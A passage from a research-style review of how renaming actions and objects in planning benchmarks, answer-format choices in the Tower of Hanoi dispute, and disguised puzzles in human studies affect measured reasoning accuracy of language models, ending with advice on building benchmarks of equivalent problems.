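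| o1 | 95.7 → 98.5 | 74.3 → 83.3 | 31.5 → 97.3 |
| GPT-5 | 99.3 → 99.7 | 98.1 → 98.3 | 92.5 → 99.0 |

o1's gain of almost 66 points on random strings is by far the largest. It also reversed the usual order, making random strings easier for o1 than irrelevant words. Goh and colleagues suggest that the code-like layout leads the model to treat names as variables, as it would in a program. This is plausible, because programmers choose variable names freely and a model trained on code has seen many meaningless ones.

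The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the layout, because the new prompt also explains what each action is for and how the parts of the procedure fit together. Goh and colleagues describe it as offering expert knowledge. With this extra advice, the prompt is no longer equivalent to the original. Testing the same advice in ordinary sentences, and the original rules in JSON, would show which of the two changes helped.

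The baselines raise further doubts. The structured prompts always included a solved example, while the plain-text figure is the better of the results with and without one. For GPT-4 on the version with irrelevant words, the plain-text figure is zero, but Valmeekam and colleagues had reported 4.3% with one example in plain text, slightly better than the 3.8% for the structured prompt.

Goh and colleagues also loosened the marking of the random-string tasks, so that extra words and symbols in an answer no longer counted as errors. If the older baselines were marked more strictly, some of the gain came from the looser marking. One accepted answer format puts the word "stack" next to the random string that replaces it. A model that writes this has either recognised Blocksworld or found the word in its prompt.

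GPT-5 had the least need for the structured prompt. In plain text, its scores with original names and with random strings already differed by less than seven points, and the structured prompt cut that gap to less than one point.

### A validator and a second attempt

A prompt can also be one part of a larger system that checks the model's answers. Du, Wang and Hashimoto (2026), in *Lexical-Prior-Free Planning*, built such a system for Mystery Blocksworld, the PlanBench version with irrelevant words. It works in a loop:

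1. One component extracts constraints from the task, such as which facts each action needs.
2. The language model writes a plan, and another component translates it into the Mystery names.
3. A program looks for obvious errors, a simulator executes the steps one by one, and VAL makes the final check.
4. If the plan fails, a repair component uses the error report to guide the next attempt.

In the worked example, the goal is to have block a on block c. The model's first plan puts b on c and then a on c as well. The simulator reports that c is no longer clear, and the model plans again. The second plan works, although it needlessly puts a on b and takes it off again.

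On 600 tasks, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each solved 46.2% with this system, and o1-mini solved 48.0%. Without it, their best scores were 4.3% for GPT-4, 0.8% for GPT-4o and 19.1% for o1-mini. The system gave the models several attempts, with an error report after each, but the unaided models had only one attempt, so the higher scores don't show that the models got better at the original test.

Du and colleagues call the system symbol-agnostic, meaning it relies only on the structure of the rules. But in their example, the language model writes "pick-up b" and "stack b c", and the translation into Mystery names comes afterwards. The model therefore plans in familiar words, which removes the difficulty the renaming was meant to create.

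They also weakened parts of the system to see which mattered. Replacing the repair component with a fresh start after each failure lowered GPT-4's score by 10.4 points, the largest loss. GPT-4 still solved 35.8% of the problems, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the system. Every version kept the translation step, so its contribution is unknown.

Du and colleagues suggest that validation and repair matter more than a model's own ability, because the three models' final scores were similar. This is hard to accept, since GPT-5 scored 98.1% on irrelevant words with a plain prompt and a single attempt.

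### Restating a problem to make it easier

In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether restating a hard problem before solving it, as people often do, helps language models. They used eight models and 2,128 problems in mathematics, logic and programming. They allowed only rewrites that kept the problem's meaning, constraints, goal and required form of answer, and that revealed nothing about the solution.

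There were three kinds of rewrite. Decomposition lists the subgoals. Typed reformulation presents the problem as a different kind of task, such as checking a result instead of computing it. Concept reduction removes the story and states the relations directly.

On the first half of the problems, the models averaged 56.0% with the original wording and 83.6% when a problem counted as solved if any version of it led to a correct answer. The second score rises with the number of attempts, so Zhang and colleagues ran a control with GPT-4o-mini. It solved 43.7% in one attempt, 54.8% in at least one of six attempts, and 60.3% with at least one of the original wording and five free paraphrases. With the structured rewrites it solved 76.0%, so the rewrites helped much more than repeated attempts did.

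Choosing a rewrite without knowing the answer is harder. Zhang and colleagues derived a simple rule from the first half of the problems and applied it to the second half. The rule rewrote 199 of the 1,064 problems, and accuracy on those rose by 11 points on average. When GPT-4o chose the rewrites without the rule, accuracy on the rewritten problems fell by 5.6 points. Over the whole second half, the rule raised accuracy only from 61.7% to 63.8%. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained 31 points, which pulled up the 11-point average. The other seven models gained about eight points on average.

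There is very little evidence about planning. Only 46 problems were in that category, which here means scheduling under constraints, and all of them were in the first half. Typed reformulation raised scores on them by 33.6 points, but that figure counts the best of several rewrites, and nobody has tested it on new planning problems.

Some of the rewrites also change more than the wording. In one programming task, GPT-4o-mini is asked to add a tuple to a list and fails because it changes the list in place. When asked instead what the list should look like afterwards, it returns a new list and passes. That rewrite seems to have cleared up an ambiguity, which is useful to a programmer but adds information. In another case, the rewrite added detail to a question about causes, and the model got it wrong. Even a list of subgoals that follows strictly from the problem saves the solver from having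 to work them out. Such versions have the same correct answers, but a difference in scores between them combines the effect of the wording with the effect of the added help.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A disagreement over the Tower of Hanoi showed how much results can depend on the form of answer required. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, for the complete list of moves and checked it with a simulator. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and most had a limit of about 64,000 tokens. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to almost zero. Near the collapse, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

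The number of moves grows quickly. To move n disks, a player must first move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then the largest disk, and then the smaller ones again. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves,

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1,

which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves and fifteen take 32,767.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment had mistaken a limit on output length for a failure to reason. At his estimate of ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 15 disks needs about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. He instead asked for a Lua function that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", each in under 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, and Lawsen reports no exact scores. He notes in a footnote that he couldn't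 afford enough trials for strong statistics.

Running the program produces the list, so the two answers contain the same moves. But the program only has to express the three-part method above, and it is equally short for three disks or fifteen. It is also a standard exercise that models have almost certainly seen in training. Writing out the list for 15 disks requires applying the method thousands of times and keeping track of every disk. If a model got each move right with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others, it would complete the 255 moves for eight disks 77% of the time and the 32,767 moves for 15 disks practically never. To have an even chance with 15 disks, it would need an error rate of about one in 47,000 moves.

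So asking for the program tests whether a model knows or can work out the method, and asking for the list tests whether it can carry the method out. Neither is a good test of whether it can plan an unfamiliar task, because this puzzle's solution is so well known. The solver-assisted EHOP tests changed the required answer in a similar way.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues responded to their critics by removing puzzles with more than 12 disks, but pointed out that the collapse happens well within the token limit. A list for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the first error typically came around move 40. Stopping deliberately to keep the answer short, as a model quoted by Lawsen did, can't explain an illegal move early in the list. Supplying the method in the prompt didn't help, so the models' main trouble seems to have been carrying it out.

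Lawsen was clearly right about another puzzle in the study, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models as failing when they didn't find one. They now use only smaller versions, and the models already struggled with three pairs.

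### One move at a time

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether long answers were the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. Each request started from the state that the previous moves had reached. Over ten trials at each size, the model still struggled at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled from four disks and often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

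In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 choose one move at a time while a program tracked the disks, blocked illegal moves and returned the new state. Performance collapsed at fewer disks than when the same models wrote the full list of moves. The models kept returning to earlier states and often repeated the same moves from there. Su and colleagues suggest that a model can rely on solutions it remembers from training when it writes the whole list, but that this is harder when it chooses each move separately. The exact point of collapse is uncertain because they ran each test only once, with standard models and at most eight disks.

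In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Each request contained only the strategy, the current state and the previous move. Their system asked for every move several times and accepted the first answer that was three votes ahead of any other. It also threw away answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because these were wrong more often.

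Voting makes an enormous difference over a million steps. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer. The right one then gets k votes ahead first with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, voting leaves about one wrong decision in a billion, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, a million correct moves in a row would be practically impossible. The calculation assumes independent errors, but in practice a few steps were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds.

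"One move at a time" therefore describes very different tests. Su and colleagues' models had to choose a strategy and received a growing history of their own moves. gpt-4.1-mini received the strategy in every request but no history beyond the last move, and voting corrected its errors. Its success shows that a system can carry out a known method reliably, but Meyerson and colleagues deliberately did not test whether it could find the method.

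### Collapse or accumulated errors

Accuracy can drop suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, varying c between tests. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't work, and gave the models a rule for which disk to move. The model writes the move number in binary and finds the rightmost 1. The position of that 1, counted from the right, gives the disk to move, counted from the smallest. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves.

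Accuracy still fell steeply as c increased. Raju and Netrapalli explain this by small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant parts of its text. These errors add up as the text gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token when their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the level of noise and q for the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When q is 2, accuracy simplifies to

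a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 0.0001, a value chosen only for illustration, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100, 22% for 200 and 6% for 400. This looks like a collapse on a graph, even though the noise level stays the same.

The formula fitted most of the eight tasks well. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt made the model follow one fixed method. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves, so the fit is stronger evidence for a gradual decline than for the proposed cause. That cause also doesn't fully explain one result from Shojaee and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with twelve.

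An individual error can look less random. *BeyondBench* (2025) reproduces an answer to the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi from Qwen3-4B, a small model, with its reasoning mode off. The first 22 moves are correct. Move 23 is 10111 in binary, and the final 1 means that the smallest disk should move, but the answer moves the fifth-smallest, which breaks the rules. The answer then lists another 40 invalid moves and incorrectly marks the puzzle as solved at move 63, although the solution takes 127 moves. *BeyondBench* classifies this as a failure to keep track of the state.

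All these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. There seem to be no published tests in which the strongest models of 2026 write out the full list, so it's unknown how many disks they could manage. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on large competition tasks suggest it would manage well over eight.

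## Why accuracy changes and what that shows about generalisation

When a model solves a planning task under one set of names but fails it under another, it may have recalled a solution to the first version, relied on the ordinary meanings of its words, lost track of strange symbols in the second, or run out of tokens. These causes have different implications for how the model would handle an entirely new planning problem, so a difference in accuracy between the two versions is, on its own, weak evidence about generalisation.

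### Four explanations

One explanation is that the model recalls the solution from training data that included the same problem or a similar one, and that renaming hides the similarity.

Another explanation is that models use word meanings as cues. "Unstack" suggests that one thing must be on top of another and won't be there afterwards, so a model can work out much of a plan without using the stated rules. Renaming the action "feast" removes that cue.

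It's also possible that the model understands the rules but makes more tracking errors. It has to copy strings like "wio5amhq7814n006" exactly and keep track of which facts are true of which objects, and one mistake can make a plan invalid.

Finally, the new version may use up more of a limited reasoning budget. The model could solve the task, but it uses tokens to work out what each name does and sometimes reaches the token limit before it finishes.

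| Explanation | New tasks with familiar names | Failed answers after renaming | What should restore accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| recall | mostly fail | a plan for some other task, or none | saying which problem it is |
| word cues | succeed | steps that misread the rules | sensible names |
| tracking errors | succeed | nearly correct plans with a slip | shorter plans, names that are easy to tell apart, a validator |
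| budget | succeed | unfinished answers | more tokens |

### How well each one fits

Recall of whole solutions can't explain the strongest models' current results. Corrêa and colleagues generated new tasks, and some of the plans are so long that memorisation seems implausible. GPT-5 found one with 1,729 steps in Miconic, the lift domain.

A model might still recall a method. Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld tasks with the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks from scratch. If it relied on recalled methods to solve the renamed tasks, its total should have fallen more in the domains that it didn't recognise. But its total fell by seven tasks both in the four domains that it recognised behind the random strings (from 104 to 97) and in the four that it never recognised (from 141 to 134). This comparison is not conclusive, because two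 of the unrecognised domains, Childsnack and Spanner, have repetitive solutions that suit language models, and a model can use what it knows about a domain without writing down its name.

The best-supported explanation is that models rely on word cues. GPT-4o's programs did as well with squirrels and nuts as with ferries and cars, but less than half as well with anonymous names. QwQ-32B did far better with the original Blocksworld names than with invented words, and did worst with opposites, as this explanation predicts. On Go To Object, o4-mini regained almost all of its accuracy once it had replaced the hostile names with its own. The cues clearly aren't essential, though, since Gemini 3.1 Pro does nearly as well without them.

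The evidence on tracking errors is mixed. Qwen 2.5-72B's additional failures were malformed or forbidden actions, as slips would produce, and in general game playing, models did worse with look-alike placeholders than with random strings. But the planner LPG did no better starting from GPT-4's plans for renamed tasks than from an empty plan, so those plans can't have been near misses. Copying errors also don't explain why opposites lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy more than invented words did, because "grasp" is no harder to copy than "flixate".

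The token budget matters only in some experiments. In most of the DeepSeek-R1 failures that Duchnowski and colleagues read in EHOP, the model had reached its token limit, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit on renamed tasks. But DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for less time with the most damaging optimised names than with the original ones, so a larger budget would probably not have helped there.

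The explanations also overlap. A model that loses its cues has to go back to the rules for every step, which uses more tokens and creates more chances for error. Losing the cues may therefore lead to tracking errors and exhausted token budgets, which then produce wrong answers. How much each factor contributes seems to vary from model to model.

### Reasoning or reciting

The best-known attempt to separate recall from a general method, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), predates reasoning models. Wu, Qiu and colleagues took tasks that language models did well and changed a background condition to make what they called counterfactual tasks. For example, 15 + 26 is 41 in base ten but 42 in base nine, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. The 11 tasks also included chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero.

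A counterfactual version of a task keeps the procedure but changes the answers, so it isn't equivalent to the original in the way a renamed planning task is. People can add in base nine if they know how to add and carry, but not if they have only memorised sums.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 all did substantially worse under the changed conditions, although they usually beat random guessing. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the new condition by asking a much simpler question, such as which number comes after a given one in base nine. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the main task. Researchers studying planning could run a similar check by asking a model what a renamed action requires before asking it for a plan.

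Two results suggested that the models relied on memory. Models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rare. As the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy also fell more slowly in base ten than in other bases. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of memorised answers, which don't get harder to retrieve as the sums get longer. But a model that used the same procedure in every base and made fewer mistakes in base ten would show the same pattern, so tracking errors could explain this second result just as well.

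Models that did better on the ordinary tasks also tended to do better on the counterfactual ones, and GPT-4 tended to do better on easier instances of both. According to the paper, reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum", so it doesn't conclude that the models were only reciting.

It also acknowledges that the changed task can be harder in itself. Base eleven needs an extra digit, and a musician asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Renamed planning tasks avoid this problem because the plans correspond step by step. But all the experiments are limited because nobody can be sure how often the "unfamiliar" version appeared in the models' training data.

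### The renamed Natural Number Game

If renaming mainly adds work, a model with enough time should keep its accuracy but take longer. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, found roughly this pattern in formal mathematics. The Natural Number Game teaches people to write proofs in Lean, a language whose compiler checks every step. Players prove familiar facts about addition, multiplication and order, using only the basic axioms for whole numbers and whatever they have already proved.

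Li took 68 theorems from the game and scrambled the names of every definition, operator, axiom and theorem at six noise levels. At noise level λ, each character had a λ^2.5 chance of being replaced, which is about 2% at λ = 0.2, about 28% at λ = 0.6 and 100% at λ = 1. The program also inserted and deleted some characters. Five models each attempted every theorem five times at each level. The prompt contained the renamed definitions, the earlier theorems and the permitted proof commands.

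All five models took significantly longer on the scrambled versions. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li classes as general models, also proved significantly fewer theorems. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model specialised in proofs, showed no significant change in accuracy.

Li describes this as maintaining the same accuracy, which is slightly stronger than the statistics support. The test checks whether scores differ between the six levels by more than chance would produce. For GPT-5 the p-value was 0.086, so if scrambling had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. With five runs per level, the test could easily miss a modest loss in accuracy.

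Scrambling the names also leaves the structure of arithmetic in place. A model might recognise it, particularly since the proof commands keep their names and one of them is "induction". Li reports that no model translated the terms back or mentioned the standard axioms. This is weak evidence for GPT-5, because OpenAI doesn't publish its models' raw reasoning. Partly scrambled names sometimes lowered accuracy more than fully scrambled ones, and Li suspects the remnants of familiar words distract the models.

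### How people cope with disguised puzzles

Psychologists have studied the same question in people since the 1970s, mainly with the Tower of Hanoi. John Hayes and Herbert Simon disguised the three-disk puzzle as stories about three monsters with three globes. In Monster Move, the monsters pass the globes around. In Monster Change, each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size.

| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
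|---|---|---|
| a disk (smaller) | a globe (larger) | a monster (larger) |
| a peg | a monster | a globe size |
| move a disk to another peg | pass a globe to another monster | change the size of a monster's globe |
| only the top disk on a peg can move | a monster with two globes can pass on only the larger | if two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's can change |
| no disk may go on a smaller one | no globe may go to a monster holding a larger one | no globe may become the same size as a larger monster's |

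Each version has the same 27 arrangements, since each of three disks can be on any of three pegs, and the same moves between them. Yet people found some versions much harder than others. According to Lewis and Spoor (1993), in *Thinking With a Mouse*, Hayes and Simon reported average solution times of under two minutes for the Tower of Hanoi and about half an hour for Monster Change. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, reported that Monster Change was about twice as hard as Monster Move, and that the hardest version was 16 times as hard as the easiest, which used the original disks and pegs.

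A 1985 study by Kenneth Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon traced these differences to working memory. To check a move in Monster Change, a person has to imagine the globe at its new size and hold that image in mind while comparing it with another monster's globe. In Monster Move the globe keeps its size, so there is less to imagine. With the physical puzzle, a person can check a move by looking at the pegs. People also took longer to learn the rules of Monster Change.

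A few extra seconds per move wouldn't add up to half an hour. People spent most of their time making slow, often illegal moves, and at the end of that phase they were as far from the goal as at the start. They then solved the puzzle in about a minute, with few errors and at nearly the same speed in every version. The researchers argue that people couldn't plan even two moves ahead until they had practised the rules enough to apply them without effort, which took much longer in the harder versions.

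Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer simulation of this process with a working memory of about five items. On one Monster Change problem, it averaged 12 legal and 10 illegal moves, while people averaged 13 and 10. Its move choices correlated with people's at 0.70, compared with 0.44 for a program that moved at random.

Lewis and Spoor emphasise more what people can picture. Everyday objects don't change size when someone wants them to, so people have no intuition to draw on in Monster Change. When students could click on the monsters and see the result, they took about half as long as with pencil and paper (23 minutes against 42 in one comparison), though these averages are rough because only six people used pencil and paper. On the Tower of Hanoi, however, people took longer on screen and made about four times as many moves.

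Changing only a problem's story doesn't necessarily make it harder. Other psychologists in the 1970s replaced the missionaries and cannibals of a river-crossing puzzle with elves and men, and found no measurable change in solution times or moves.

### Does human difficulty excuse the models?

People who solved Monster Change had presumably never heard of it and had to work it out from the rules, yet they took many times longer than people took to solve the Tower of Hanoi. So a solver can reason and still be very sensitive to how a problem is stated, which weakens the argument that such sensitivity shows a lack of reasoning. The psychologists measured time, but under a five-minute limit much of the difference would have appeared as lower accuracy on Monster Change. A token limit can have the same effect on a model.

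The human and model results are only partly comparable. The psychologists attribute people's difficulty to the limits of human memory, while a language model has the rules in its prompt and can write down every intermediate state. The monster stories also change what a person has to imagine, but a renamed Blocksworld task changes only the labels. The closest human counterpart to that renaming may be the swap of cannibals for elves, which didn't hurt performance. However, elves make sense as passengers in a boat, while "feast" makes no sense as a way of lifting a block. A direct comparison would need people to solve renamed planning tasks, which the volunteers in the early Blocksworld study didn't do.

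Wu and colleagues expect people to do worse under unfamiliar conditions when they have little time, but not necessarily when they have plenty. They borrow linguists' distinction between competence, what someone can do in principle, and performance, what they manage on a given occasion. The monster experiments fit this hypothesis about people well. If it also holds for models, a larger reasoning budget should shrink the gap.

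### From a drop in accuracy to brittle generalisation

The argument that a drop exposes a lack of reasoning has several steps:

1. The original and renamed tasks have the same plans.
2. A solver that worked from the stated rules would therefore do equally well on both.
3. The model does much worse on the renamed tasks.
4. So it doesn't solve the original tasks by working from the rules.
5. It must be relying on familiar material, so its success won't carry over to unfamiliar problems.

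Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which created PlanBench, made the most influential case of this kind. Its evidence against standard language models was strong, since they failed nearly all the renamed tasks and explaining the names helped GPT-4 little. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that such models work by "approximate retrieval". In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) credit standard models with impressive abilities at what psychologists call System 1, or fast, intuitive judgement.

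The group treated o1 differently from the start, describing it as an approximate reasoner, but still found signs that o1-preview often didn't use the rules. When no valid plan existed, the model still produced a full plan in 54% of cases with the original names and in 79% with random strings.

Kambhampati's current working hypothesis, reported in Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, is that reasoning models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He thinks that most of the time they probably don't learn the underlying algorithm. On this account, the extra text in a long chain of reasoning makes a correct answer more likely to surface, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this account and told the magazine that the company's models reason as a person would.

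Recent renaming results count mainly against step 3. GPT-4.1 fits the argument, since it solved 20 of the competition tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set but none of the renamed ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, kept most of their totals after the renaming. Corrêa and colleagues accept that names still help these two models, but argue that their scores on the renamed tasks are too high for models that only match familiar words.

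The other steps have weaknesses that don't depend on which model is tested. One step is that the tasks have the same plans. This is certain for PDDL files, but the English prompts in PlanBench also differ in wording. Another is that a rule-based solver would do equally well on them. This is true of classical planners but not of people, because it holds only for a solver that makes no mistakes and has ample time.

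If accuracy changes when a task's names are changed, the model's performance on the original task depends partly on the names, but the model may still be using the rules there. It might reason from the rules in both versions and use familiar names to save effort. It might instead take shortcuts whenever the names allow it and fall back on the rules when they don't. A good score on renamed tasks is therefore evidence that a model can plan without familiar names, but it may not usually plan that way.

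The weakest step is the last one, from unfamiliar names to unfamiliar problems. New planning domains nearly always have sensible names, so a model that relies on word cues would cope with them quite well, and only a model that relies on recall would do badly. The claim that generalisation is brittle therefore depends on the recall explanation, which fits the strongest models worst. That claim was reasonable for GPT-4, but the renaming results give it little support for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

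### No method, an unreliable one or an expensive one

"The model can't reason" can mean that it has no general method, that it has one but applies it unreliably, or that applying it takes more work in some versions of a problem than in others. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning. On this view, reliability matters most, and small differences in it can have large effects.

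Suppose a model gets 99.9% of steps right with the original names and 99% with new ones, and its errors are independent. It will score about 99% and 90% on ten-step plans, a gap of nine points. On 100-step plans, the scores will be about 90% and 37%, a gap of 54 points, even though the method and the two error rates are the same. If slips cause the gap, it should be small on short plans and grow with length, at least until both scores approach zero.

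Repeated attempts help distinguish an unreliable solver from one with no method. If a validator checks each plan, a few more tries should help an unreliable solver a lot and a solver with no method almost not at all. GPT-4 looks like a solver with no method on renamed Blocksworld, where further tries and error reports corrected few of its failures. DeepSeek-R1 looks more like an unreliable solver on Go To Object, where up to three checked attempts more than doubled its score under optimised names. In the Natural Number Game, the reasoning models mainly took longer when problems were restated.

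The distinction matters in practice. If a model is unreliable, a validator and a few retries may be enough, and if renaming only makes it slower, the user pays for more tokens. A missing method is harder to make up for. These cases are harder to tell apart when the budget is fixed, because a method that takes too long produces the same blank answer as no method.

To get closer to the cause, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same Blocksworld tasks, one with the standard names throughout and the other with new random names in every task. They could then test both on names that appeared in neither copy's training. If the copy trained on standard names improves only on those names, it has learned something tied to the words. The copy trained on changing names can't have relied on any particular word, so its improvement on the new names would have to come from the structure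 of the tasks. A third copy without this training is also necessary, because almost every language model has already been trained on text about Blocksworld.

Examples in a prompt are a much weaker form of training, and they only partly close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 16 worked additions in each base. The accuracy gap between base 10 and the other bases narrowed, but it stayed substantial for bases 9, 11 and 16, and the benefit levelled off as the number of examples approached 16.

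Even successful training wouldn't show which method a model had learned. Kambhampati's group found in 2025 that replacing the correct reasoning traces in a model's training data with incorrect or irrelevant ones didn't worsen its performance on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct traces also sometimes reached the right answer through invalid steps. These results are a reason to be cautious about any conclusion drawn from a model's reasoning, including the finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro never recognised four of the renamed domains.

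### Why equal scores do not prove a general method

A model that scores the same on the original and renamed versions may have translated the new names back and used what it remembered, as QwQ-32B did with random strings. Such a model would do well on any restatement it could translate back, but badly on a domain absent from its training data.

A model may instead have a method that ignores names but works in only one domain. For example, putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks solves any ordinary Blocksworld task, whatever the blocks are called. This method doesn't work in Sokoban, and it would fail in Blocksworld if the table had room for only three stacks. Renaming can't reveal this limitation because it doesn't change the rules.

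*Beyond Memorization* gives the clearest demonstration, using the Muddy Children puzzle, in which each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. In the two-child version, their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. A muddy child who sees a clean face knows that the mud is her own, and once she says so, the other child knows that he is clean. More generally, if every child can see all the others, k children are muddy and the father announces that at least q are, the muddy children find out that they are muddy in round k − q + 1.

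*Beyond Memorization* varies the story and the difficulty of the inference separately. It uses three classic stories and four new ones, such as gymnasts who learn which of their teammates have reached the final. In the easy version, all ten participants see all the others and the formula applies. In the hard version, each sees only a random selection of the others. No formula works there, so the solver has to list the possible situations and strike out those that the answers so far rule out. After the announcement that at least eight of the ten are marked, 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 situations are possible.

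The table shows macro-F1 scores for each version, first for the classic stories and then for the new ones. Macro-F1 averages performance over the puzzles whose answer is yes and those whose answer is no. A perfect score is 1, and tossing a coin would give about 0.5.

| Model | Everyone sees everyone | Each sees a random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 0.60 |
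| GPT-5 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.34 → 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 → 0.94 | 0.28 → 0.08 |

The hard version makes it doubtful that the models can reason about what others know. The easy version alone might suggest that they can, because three models are as accurate on new stories as on old ones. The paper concludes that the models succeed by reducing a puzzle to a structure they know.

The paper acknowledges, however, that the hard version is also more difficult to work through. Even a model with a fully general method could make mistakes while tracking 56 situations and several rounds of other people's answers. Testing models on hard puzzles of increasing size would help distinguish the two explanations. A model that can eliminate situations but makes slips should do well on the smallest puzzles, while a model that can only apply the formula should fail as soon as the formula stops working.

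GPT-5's results are harder to explain by difficulty alone. The hard puzzles are logically identical under every story, yet GPT-5 did much better with the new stories, such as the one about gymnasts, than with the classic ones about muddy children and blue-eyed islanders. A likely reason is that the classic stories lead the model to use the standard solution, which is wrong for these puzzles.

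## Building a benchmark of equivalent problems

Many comparisons so far are hard to interpret because the two versions of a problem differed in more ways than the researchers intended. Benchmark designers can avoid most of this trouble by using a program to generate every version from the same formal description, and by checking the versions against each other before testing any model.

### The construction, step by step

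1. Write a planning domain in PDDL, or take an existing one, and generate random starting states and goals for it.
2. Run a classical planner on each task. Keep its plan as a reference solution and record how hard the task is, for example by the number of objects and the length of the shortest plan.
3. Make the equivalent versions by changing one thing at a time, such as the names or the notation. Then add a few combinations.
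4. Turn each version into a prompt with fixed templates.
5. Check that the versions really are equivalent.
6. Test the models. Execute every answer with a validator in the version that the model received and also, after translation, in the original.

Valmeekam and colleagues organised PlanBench in roughly this way. Adding a domain requires only a domain file, a problem generator and a translator between PDDL and English, because the rest of the program works for any domain. In *ACTIONREASONINGBENCH*, Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024) built a similar pipeline for 13 planning domains and added a stage that computes which facts are true after each action and which actions are possible next. With this information, a benchmark can also include simpler questions, such as what is true after five given steps. A model that fails these questions in the renamed version has trouble with the rules, before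 any planning starts.

If the versions of a problem are isomorphic, their shortest plans have the same length, so difficulty needs to be measured only once for each problem family. For large tasks, finding the shortest plan may be infeasible. The length of the best plan that a planner finds is then only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one.

Changing one thing at a time shows what caused a drop in scores, but it can miss changes that do harm only together. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), for example, four models that wrote formal descriptions of Blocksworld problems coped well with new names, but their scores fell by two thirds or more when each renamed problem also came with an extra constraint. Constraints can make ordinary problems harder too, so a benchmark needs all four combinations of naming and constraint to measure the joint effect.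 Suppose a model solves 90% of ordinary tasks, 85% of renamed ones, 60% of ordinary ones with a constraint and 20% of those with both changes. Renaming then lowers the score by 5 points without the constraint and by 40 points with it.

The two validations in the last step should always agree. If a plan works in the renamed version but its translation fails in the original, the benchmark itself contains a mistake.

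### A missing precondition

Suppose someone renames Blocksworld with the Mystery words and accidentally leaves out one precondition. "Attack x", the new name for picking up a block, should require province x, planet x and harmony. If province x is missing, the hand can pick up a block from the table even when another block sits on top of it.

In the two-block task from the start of this report, a craves b (red is on blue) and the goal is that b craves a. The correct plan has four steps. The faulty version also allows a plan with two:

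| Step | Facts it needs | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| attack b | planet b, harmony | a craves b, province a, pain b |
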